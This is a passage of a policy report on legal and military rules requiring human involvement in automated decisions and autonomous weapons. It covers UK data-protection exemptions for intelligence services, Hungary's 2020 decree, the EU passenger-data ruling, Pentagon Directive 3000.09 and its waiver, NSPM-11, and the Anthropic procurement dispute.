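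Article 9 of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's 2018 update of its data-protection treaty, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having their views taken into consideration". This is a right to a hearing more than a right to a human decision-maker, and a state can override it with a law that contains suitable safeguards. But the treaty covers intelligence services by default. Article 11 allows exceptions for national security and defence only if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate, and it still requires independent and effective supervision.

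The Council of Europe exempted much more in its AI treaty six years later, which fits the claim that exemptions widen as competition over AI grows. But governments have also been slow to accept the earlier, stricter treaty, Convention 108+, which needs 38 ratifications to take effect and still lacked them in 2025.

### A rule for British spies

Britain's parliament wrote a human-involvement rule for MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, while the country was still in the EU. Part 4 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which follows Convention 108+, bars these services from making entirely automated decisions that significantly affect a person unless a law, the person's consent or a contract permits it. If the service relies on a law, section 97 requires it to notify the person of the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has a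 month to ask the service to reconsider the decision or make a new one that is not entirely automated.

So at least one member state filled the gap that the EU treaties leave around national security. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since weakened the rule by rewriting all three branches of British data-protection law, with effect from February 2026.

| | Firms and ordinary public bodies | Police | Intelligence services |
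|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Lawful with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Lawful with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Unlawful unless a law, consent or a contract permits them |
| What makes a decision fully automated | No meaningful human involvement | No meaningful human involvement | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it |
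| Exit on security grounds | Exemption if national security requires it | Late human review, or exemption if national security requires it | Exemption if national security requires it |

The intelligence services are the only group that kept a general ban, but the new test in the middle row makes it easy to avoid because it requires only that a person have an opportunity to intervene. Suppose a vetting system rejects 200 applicants overnight and an officer has an hour to override any of the results but never opens the list. The decisions would count as fully automated in a bank or a police force, because nobody was meaningfully involved, but probably not in MI5, because the officer could have intervened.

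The services can also be exempt from the ban altogether. Under the Act's chapter on *Exemptions* (2018), none of the rights in Part 4 apply where safeguarding national security requires an exemption. The services usually judge this themselves, but a cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of the need. A certificate may describe the data in general terms and apply to the future, so it can cover many cases in advance.

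James Cleverly, then home secretary, signed a national security certificate for MI5 on 1 July 2024. The UK government's *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State* lists the two sections on automated decisions among the provisions that MI5 need not follow. It covers data about job applicants, staff, vetting, security cameras and suppliers as well as operational data, and it extends to companies and government departments that process data for MI5.

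The reasons in the certificate are mostly about secrecy. Secrecy is a reason to exempt MI5 from notifying the target of an investigation about a decision, but not a reason to let a machine make that decision. The certificate does not mention speed or foreign rivals, and having a person read each job application would be unlikely to make MI5 fall behind Russian intelligence.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, interprets the exemption more narrowly. The ICO's *Exemptions* advises the services to apply it case by case, and only if compliance would create a real possibility of harm to national security. A service that can follow a rule without such harm must do so, even if it has a certificate. By that standard, MI5 should seldom need to leave a recruitment decision entirely to a machine. The ICO can ask a service to justify using the exemption,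 but the exemption also applies to some of the ICO's own powers. Privacy International, a campaign group, called the certificate system opaque and undemocratic when Parliament debated the original bill.

### Human review that comes later

British police used to have a rule much like the EU's. They could not take a significant decision by machine alone unless a law required or authorised it. Now they generally can, provided they tell the person about the decision, hear any objections and offer human intervention on request.

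Section 50C of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* lets law enforcement bodies skip the safeguards for automated decisions when this is necessary to protect national security, public security, a criminal investigation or the rights of others. They must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

Suppose police software matches a woman with a terrorism suspect and adds her to a list of people to stop at ports. Normally the force would have to tell her, and an officer would review the match if she asked. If telling her could ruin an investigation, the force may withhold the information, but an officer must then review the match without being asked. The security exemption therefore requires more human review than the ordinary rule, which relies on people to request it. Its weakness is that the Act sets no deadline for the review. During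 a wave of attacks, a force might argue that a review was not practicable for weeks, while officers continued to stop her.

This arrangement only postpones human review, but two broader provisions may remove it where national security is at stake. The 2025 Act also lets police disregard any individual right if national security requires it, according to the ICO's *National security exemption*. The duty to reconsider is in the same chapter of the law as those rights, so a force could probably claim exemption from it too. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, police who work with the intelligence services can also operate under the services' data-protection rules if the home secretary designates the operation as necessary for national security. The easier test of an "opportunity" to intervene would then apply to them.

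Britain loosened the rule for companies without citing security. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes a "more permissive framework" for automated decisions and lists simpler rules and innovation among the Act's aims. Ministers can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of human involvement counts as meaningful.

The European Commission tried something similar in November 2025, in a proposal separate from the Omnibus that delayed the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions. The Council's compromise draft of February 2026 dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. As with the delay to the AI Act, the pressure to weaken rules on human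 involvement came from ordinary business in peacetime.

### Hungary's suspension of 2020

Hungary is the clearest example of a government suspending these rights in an emergency. It declared a "state of danger" over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020 and issued Decree 179/2020 on 4 May. The decree covered personal data that public bodies or companies processed to prevent, understand or contain the disease. Until the state of danger ended, it suspended "all measures" in response to requests under Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR. These articles let people see, correct or erase their data and object to its use, and they include the rule on automated decisions in Article 22.

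Organisations normally have one month to answer such a request. The decree delayed the start of that month until the day after the state of danger ended, although the organisation had to tell the person about the delay within ninety days. The decree postponed the time limits for complaints to the regulator and for lawsuits in the same way, and it applied to requests and cases already pending.

The decree suspended responses to requests made under Articles 15 to 22, but it left Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions in place, because that ban does not depend on a request. To let software alone order people into quarantine, a health authority still needed a law that authorised this, a contract that required it or the person's explicit consent. If it had one of these, anyone who asked for a human to review the order could be left waiting until the emergency was over, by which time a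 fourteen-day quarantine would have ended.

In 2020 this reading was less certain, because the Court had not yet ruled in the SCHUFA case. A lawyer could have argued that Article 22 only gave people a right to object, and that the decree therefore suspended the whole protection. The Court's interpretations normally apply to earlier events, so the ban was probably in force throughout. But it would have been hard to enforce, since the decree had paused complaints and lawsuits.

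Three civil liberties groups objected in a joint letter, HCLU's *Hungarian govt's decision to limit GDPR rights is disproportionate and unjustified* (2020), that the government had acted without parliament, had not explained why the restriction was necessary, and had set no end date. They asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, to examine the decree and advise the Commission on legal action. The letter includes a translation of the decree.

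The EDPB replied on 2 June with its *Statement on restrictions on data subject rights* (2020). It did not adopt the objection about parliament, noting that a "legislative measure" need not always be an act of parliament. It was firm about the missing end date, because people must be able to foresee how long a restriction will last. It added that a pandemic alone does not justify every restriction, and that postponing requests without a clear time limit would amount to a blanket suspension and violate the essence of the right. Under Article 23, a restriction that violates the essence of a right is unlawful whatever its purpose, so its benefits need not be weighed.

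The Board could not enforce this view. In a letter to the three groups the next day, the EDPB (2020) explained that only the Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. It said people could turn to the national regulator and courts, but Hungary had just slowed down those proceedings.

The suspension ended on 18 June 2020, when the government lifted the state of danger and the decree lapsed. It had lasted a little over six weeks, and no court had ruled against it. When Hungary declared a new state of danger that November, the government again gave public bodies more time to answer freedom-of-information requests but did not renew the suspension of data-protection rights.

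Hungary withdrew part of a human-involvement rule under pressure, and the rule later came back. Competition is a poor explanation for the withdrawal, because no rival stood to gain from prompt answers to Hungarian patients, and the decree treated a request for human review the same as a request to correct a misspelt name. The more likely motive was to save officials and companies work during the pandemic. Neither the groups nor the Board pointed to an automated decision that the decree had shielded, so the case is weak evidence that emergencies push governments to replace people with machines.

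### Human review of airline passengers

The Court of Justice considered a harder security case in *Ligue des droits humains* in June 2022. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data on every passenger who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights league challenged Belgium's version of the system.

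Under the directive, when the software flags a passenger, a person in the unit must review the result individually before passing it to the police. The police then may not base any decision that seriously affects the passenger on the automated result alone.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cites Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six automated matches at the first check. Without that review, the people in those rejected matches would have come to the attention of the police for no good reason.

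The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly, in ways that make it harder for reviewers to rubber-stamp the software's matches. Governments must give the units enough staff and clear criteria for reviewing matches, and the units must keep records. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result. The Court also ruled out self-learning AI that can change its own criteria without human review, since the reviewer would have nothing to check if it were impossible to work out why such a system had flagged somebody.

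The judgment allows a country that faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, to extend the screening to all flights within the EU for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. If the police urgently need a passenger's data for a later investigation, they can get the data first and the independent approval shortly afterwards. But a person must still review each match individually, so a country that screens more passengers during a terrorist threat also needs more reviewers.

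That review came from the directive itself, not from the judges. The European Parliament and the Council signed the directive in April 2016, five weeks after the bombings in Brussels. Lawmakers still required human review despite strong pressure to act against terrorism, which is evidence against the claim that such rules are abandoned where they matter most.

It is weaker evidence about competition, because the review is only a small burden. Airlines first send the data one to two days before departure, which usually leaves time for a person to look at a match. The police also benefit from the review, since without it they would chase five false leads for every real one. A unit with software that was almost never wrong would have much more reason to resent the delay. The ruling also left the mass screening itself in place, which EDRi complained about in *Mass surveillance of external travellers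 may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022).

### What courts can and cannot stop

*Ligue des droits humains* shows that a court can protect human review even in counter-terrorism. However, the Belgian constitutional court referred its questions in October 2019 and received answers only 32 months later. A challenge to the Hungarian decree that took as long would have finished about two and a half years after the decree ended. National courts can move faster, but Hungary had postponed the time limits for the lawsuits that might have tested the suspension. Courts are therefore better at constraining permanent systems than short suspensions.

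Courts also need a law that requires human review before they can insist on it. The Court of Justice could insist on human reviewers because the directive required them. EU law contains no such requirement for an intelligence service working alone with data it collected itself. British law does, but the tribunal that hears appeals against certificates can quash a certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for signing it. A person also has to find out about an automated decision before challenging it, and MI5's certificate covers the duty to tell them.

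## What rules on human judgment do armed forces set for themselves, and who can waive them?

EU law leaves armed forces to decide how much human involvement their weapons need, and the US Congress has mostly done the same. The US Department of Defense has an unusually detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current version in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, but it is an internal order, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

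### What counts as "appropriate" judgment

The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that weapons must allow. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ across weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require manual control. A commander might comply by studying a stretch of desert, concluding that only enemy tanks are there and sending a drone to search it for an hour, even if nobody sees the tank it destroys.

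Officials have described the rule as stricter than it is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS says the colonel was wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official made a similar statement to a news site in June 2026. The official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such rule.

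The official may have meant the forces' actual practice, which can be stricter than the policy requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American firm Anduril's Altius drones. They can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but the firm's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Such a practice protects human involvement only as long as the people in charge want it, and they can drop it without announcing it.

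The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets. The distinction matters because semi-autonomous weapons don't have to go through the department's strictest check.

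### Which weapons need senior approval

That check is the senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. A second approval is required before the weapon enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

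At both stages the officials verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Other checks cover testing, resistance to hacking and legality.

The Department of Defense exempts several uses from this review. The examples below are illustrations of its categories.

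| Weapon and use | What the operator can do | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship | Selects the ship | No |
| Gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship or a base | Intervene | No |
| Gun that does the same for an uncrewed vessel | Intervene | No |
| Jammer that disables enemy radar by itself | Possibly nothing after activation | No |
| Gun that fires at attacking soldiers by itself | Intervene | Yes |
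| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Possibly nothing after launch | Yes |

For crewed ships and bases, the exemption covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles come too fast or in too great a number for a person to approve each shot. This fits the exclusion version of the claim, since the drafters left out a check where speed matters most. But operators keep the power to intervene, and the exemption also depends on the danger to human life. It covers only weapons that target equipment, so a gun that selects and fires at soldiers needs the review however fast they are coming.

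The review takes place before a weapon enters use, so it delays the weapon's introduction by weeks or months rather than slowing its use in battle by seconds. Frequent software changes add to the delay, because a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings come to "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. If a drone maker issued a substantially new version every two weeks and a review took six weeks (both numbers are invented), each approval would arrive three versions late. Commanders can't avoid review by using an exempt defensive weapon to attack, because the directive requires specific approval for that too.

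### What a waiver removes

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". One of the four officials who conduct the reviews must request the waiver, so a field commander who wants one must first persuade one of those officials. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver may last, or require the officials to carry out the review later. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this last point, since emergency users of an uncertified system must still apply for permission.

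On paper, this clause lets the deputy secretary waive only the review. The military must still design the weapon for appropriate human judgment, test it, have lawyers examine it and use it in accordance with the law of war.

A waiver still weakens the duty, because the word "appropriate" means little until someone applies it to a particular weapon. In the senior review, officials from outside the service that wants the weapon help make that decision, whereas after a waiver the service would mostly make it alone. If the navy urgently wanted a boat that attacks other boats by itself, it could decide that the captain's choice of patrol area was enough judgment, without breaking the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

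Breaking Defense (2023) notes that the waiver was in the first version of the directive, so the Pentagon did not add it under pressure from a later rival. The drafters seem to have included it because they expected that a war might make the review too slow.

### Reviews that nobody will discuss

Outsiders know very little about how the department has used the review or the waiver. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or that any weapon that did had received a waiver.

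The Pentagon has never said whether no weapon had qualified for the review or officials had waived it each time. If no weapon had qualified, the review had delayed nothing in its first six years, so its survival would prove little and the statement would be irrelevant to the claim about competition. If officials had waived it each time, the review would have failed whenever it mattered, which would fit the claim.

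Since then, officials have said less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior defence expert who said in August 2023 that the process under the new version had started but the details were "not unclassified". A month later a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about reviews in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2019 statement therefore describes the position under the old directive, not necessarily the current one.

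It is also unclear what the reviews would have approved. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, but there is no official denial either. The Congressional Research Service adds that senior officials have not confirmed whether such weapons are in development, though they have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. This is the logic of the two-player game, and officials could act on it without repealing anything because the directive allows such weapons after a review.

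Congress has responded to the secrecy by requiring reports. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report, required until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, extended these duties to waivers. The secretary must notify the same committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex for sensitive details.

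This duty to notify Congress makes the waiver harder to use routinely, because a member can now ask why "urgent" needs keep arising. It doesn't give Congress a veto, and a weapon could be used in battle on the first day of a waiver that the committees don't learn about until the thirtieth. The duty also covers only waivers, so it would not reveal a decision to classify a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous, which avoids the review without a waiver.

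### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

The White House sets policy above the level of the directive. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on the use of AI across defence and intelligence. An accompanying framework required appropriate human oversight of the decisions and recommendations that high-impact AI systems produce. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

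The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". In the terms used earlier, this is a switch rather than a gate, and even a correction after the event might satisfy the definition. The memorandum also requires a chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. This makes a person answerable for what a system does, even for a strike that no human chose.

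The text mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Trump contrasts their progress with the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The government is loosening its rules while pointing to less scrupulous rivals, which is close to what the withdrawal version of the claim predicts.

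Competition over AI is a more plausible explanation for the change than party politics. New presidents often scrap their predecessors' policies, but Trump's first administration left Directive 3000.09 almost untouched. Its only revision, in May 2017, updated organisational titles and references, according to the summary of changes in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Between his two terms, AI advanced a great deal and the rivalry over it grew much stronger. Comparing one president's two terms can't rule out other explanations, such as a change of advisers.

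NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The order does not require the Pentagon to remove the duty of human judgment, and it calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. No new version appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public. It is too early to say that the update weakens the rule. The memorandum will have a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret.

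A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, and that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an accident.

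If Gallego is right, careful review gives armed forces an advantage that they would lose by dropping it. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose team wrote the 2023 version, is less worried about the rewrite because, as he told NOTUS, he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. But a commander's interest in reliability protects human judgment only while people make weapons more reliable. Once a machine makes fewer mistakes than its operator, that interest gives the commander a reason to remove the operator.

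### The Senate's attempt to write the duty into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own rules in June 2026, in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

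The text would write the duty of human judgment and the existing review process into law, so future defence secretaries could no longer abolish them with an internal order. It would also define "appropriate" more specifically by requiring weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected their targets. A separate clause would keep AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

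The committee may have gone further than the directive on supervision. The directive allows a weapon that nobody can recall after launch if the senior officials approve. A drone that loses radio contact and keeps choosing targets would be hard to reconcile with a duty to allow supervision and intervention, though this might depend largely on whether a preset time limit or search area counts as a way to stop it.

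The draft would also forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, according to NOTUS. The current directive applies only to weapons, but AI increasingly affects the stages before anyone fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise an officer could approve every strike, in line with the policy for semi-autonomous weapons, while choosing from a list that software compiled faster than anyone could check it.

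The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a legal duty to test would be much less effective without the staff to carry it out.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later in June. Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). Until Congress passes a law requiring human judgment, the American duty rests on an order that the Pentagon can change. Five days after the president called for faster adoption, both parties on the committee supported writing the duty into law. This is some evidence that rivalry does not push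 every part of a government in the same direction.

### A supplier's own limits

A company that sells AI to the military can add its own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The weapons limit was in effect a human-involvement rule set by contract. It was stricter than the directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons after a review, and no Pentagon official could waive the contract limit.

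In January 2026 Hegseth called for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its two safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products it considers a security danger.

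The government argues that no vendor should control a system that soldiers depend on. If a unit were using a model to tell incoming drones from birds, and the company disabled the model during an attack because it disapproved of the operation, soldiers could die. Voters also can't replace a company's executives the way they can replace a president who wages war badly.

This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides know before the fighting starts, because the unit can plan around the limit and use another weapon. The government could run its own copy of a model, which the company couldn't alter, and still promise not to connect it to a fully autonomous weapon. That promise wouldn't settle who sets military policy. The government has a better point there, since a firm with few rivals could use its contract terms to overrule elected officials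 on matters unrelated to safety.

Supporters of the company's limit can answer that "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law. No American statute requires a person to approve a strike, and the Pentagon can waive its own review or rewrite its own directive. A contract with the company's limit would have protected human involvement even if the government changed its policy.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence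 its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not decide whether a weapon needs human involvement.

NSPM-11 turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely see this clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

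An agency can grant an exception of up to a year to keep a vendor whose conduct conflicts with the president's policy, and the agency's head must report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The Pentagon's directive sets no maximum duration for a waiver of the senior review, so on paper an official can put an autonomous weapon into service without that review for longer than an agency can keep the vendor.

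The memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which weakens each supplier's bargaining power. If one company insists on a human decision and its rivals don't, the government can buy from the rivals, and the cautious company loses the business without changing how anyone fights. A limit shared by every leading supplier would be harder to get around, but the threat of losing federal contracts gives each of them a reason not to adopt it.

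Even so, the dispute does not show that the Pentagon wants to take people out of its decisions. If a human is always in the loop, as the defence official told NOTUS, Anthropic's weapons limit would not have restricted the department's current operations. The department may have refused the limit because it wanted to keep the option for a later war, or because it objected to any vendor setting conditions. The first motive fits the claim about competition, but the second would have led to the same dispute over a limit unrelated to human involvement.

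### A command built for speed

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to unite the separate services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for giving the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

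The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying an enemy's equipment with something cheaper. Congress must authorise a new unified command. If it does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

This plan leaves Directive 3000.09 unchanged and binding on every part of the department, but it could increase the number of weapons that reviewers have to examine. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit that develops and fields drones in large numbers, had $225 million in fiscal 2026. The department has requested about $55 billion for it in fiscal 2027, some 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a remark in the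 Senate that the department is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

The directive has no quota or deadline for reviews, and the same few officials must approve every weapon that needs one. If the number of designs rises sharply, they can let a queue build up, spend less time on each design or ask for more waivers. Of these, only a waiver would require notifying Congress. Quick approvals would leave the rule formally in force and be much harder for outsiders to detect.

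Some projects already appear to depart from the Pentagon's guidance without a formal waiver. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, which found that officials building AI weapons and other AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy. But the guidelines cover much more than human judgment, so the finding is only indirect evidence about whether projects follow the human judgment requirement.

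### Britain's version

Britain has a similar duty. The Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set before launch. British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, a commitment the United States has not made.

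As a party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, Britain must also review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. The protocol has no waiver of this review for urgent need. But a weapon that picks its own targets might pass, because the test is whether the weapon can be used lawfully.

The British paper sets out a principle but has no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review, in which named officials must sign twice, so it has no waiver clause either. The lack of a waiver could make a retreat from the principle harder to see, though it looks stricter. An American official who wants to skip the review in a war has to sign a waiver, and since the act for fiscal 2026 the department has to tell Congress. Under the British paper, an official could accept less human involvement than before simply by concluding that the context has changed.

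## How much does keeping a human in the decision cost in war?

The claim that competition undoes human-involvement rules holds only if obeying them puts an army at a real disadvantage. In war, a rule can require staff for every action and time for every decision. It can also lead to the loss of a weapon if the enemy jams the radio link to the person in charge. The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence on staff and jamming. The best evidence on time comes from the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

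### Crews in Ukraine

CSIS estimated in mid-2026 that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. A typical strike with one takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, the roles are an operator who monitors the sensors and watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

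A crew of five is a lot of labour for one cheap drone, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. But a human-involvement rule protects only the commander's job of approving targets. An army could let software fly the drone and watch for jamming, cut the crew from five to one, and still have a person approve every target. Most of the labour therefore goes to tasks that such a rule doesn't reserve for people.

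Once software does the rest, the commander could become the bottleneck. If checking and approving a target takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), one commander can approve 120 an hour. An army that attacks 1,000 targets spread evenly over an hour then needs nine commanders, which is a small burden. If it attacks all 1,000 within five minutes, it needs 100. Human approval therefore requires many commanders mainly in sudden mass attacks, and an army that still needs a pilot for each drone can't launch many such attacks.

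Keeping people out of danger is a separate matter from taking them out of the decision, though people arguing for autonomy often mix the two. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E that Iran shot down on 2 April 2026. Rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. That is a strong reason to take people out of the aircraft, but having a pilot fly it remotely would have avoided the danger just as well as using a machine that picks its own targets.

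### The radio link

Remote pilots need a connection to their drones, and CSIS calls this dependence the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. If jamming, hills or distance cut the link, most drones crash or drift off course.

Software that takes over when a drone loses its link to its operator makes a large difference. In a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the middle of each range, each success takes almost seven hand-flown drones, but fewer than one and a half with autonomous navigation. These are rough estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and crews may save the drones with this software for easier targets.

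Most of this penalty, however, comes from having a person steer the drone rather than choose the target. A pilot can choose a target while the link still works and let the software fly the last stretch. Because a person has approved that particular target, Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as semi-autonomous. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the final seconds, for instance if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

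Requiring a person to approve targets in advance usually hampers an army more than requiring that a person be able to intervene. Jamming reverses this, because nobody can intervene once the link is lost, while approval given earlier still stands. In Ukraine, a rule that required a person to be able to stop every drone until impact would therefore hamper an army far more than a rule that required a person to choose every target.

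Losing the connection to a drone limits human judgment when it happens before anyone can see the target. A drone sent to find supply trucks far behind the front must then recognise a truck by itself or return without attacking. A rule requiring human approval would forbid this mission, and the military would lose whatever advantage it would have gained by destroying the trucks.

It is unclear how many drones already work this way. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that operates by itself from start to finish. Russia has come closest with the V2U, and automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine. But the same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" when arguing that the United States should hurry. It gives no success rate for the V2U, so it doesn't show how much Russia has gained by removing the human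 from the decision.

The gain from removing the human may be modest so far, because machines have been poor at recognising targets. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that, according to a Ukrainian drone developer, automatic targeting catches less than half of targets. It also cited Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which the American targeting system Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old for AI, and the gap has probably narrowed. A machine that misses half of its targets can also be worth using if the drone would otherwise lose its link to its operator and crash.

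### Speed in Iran

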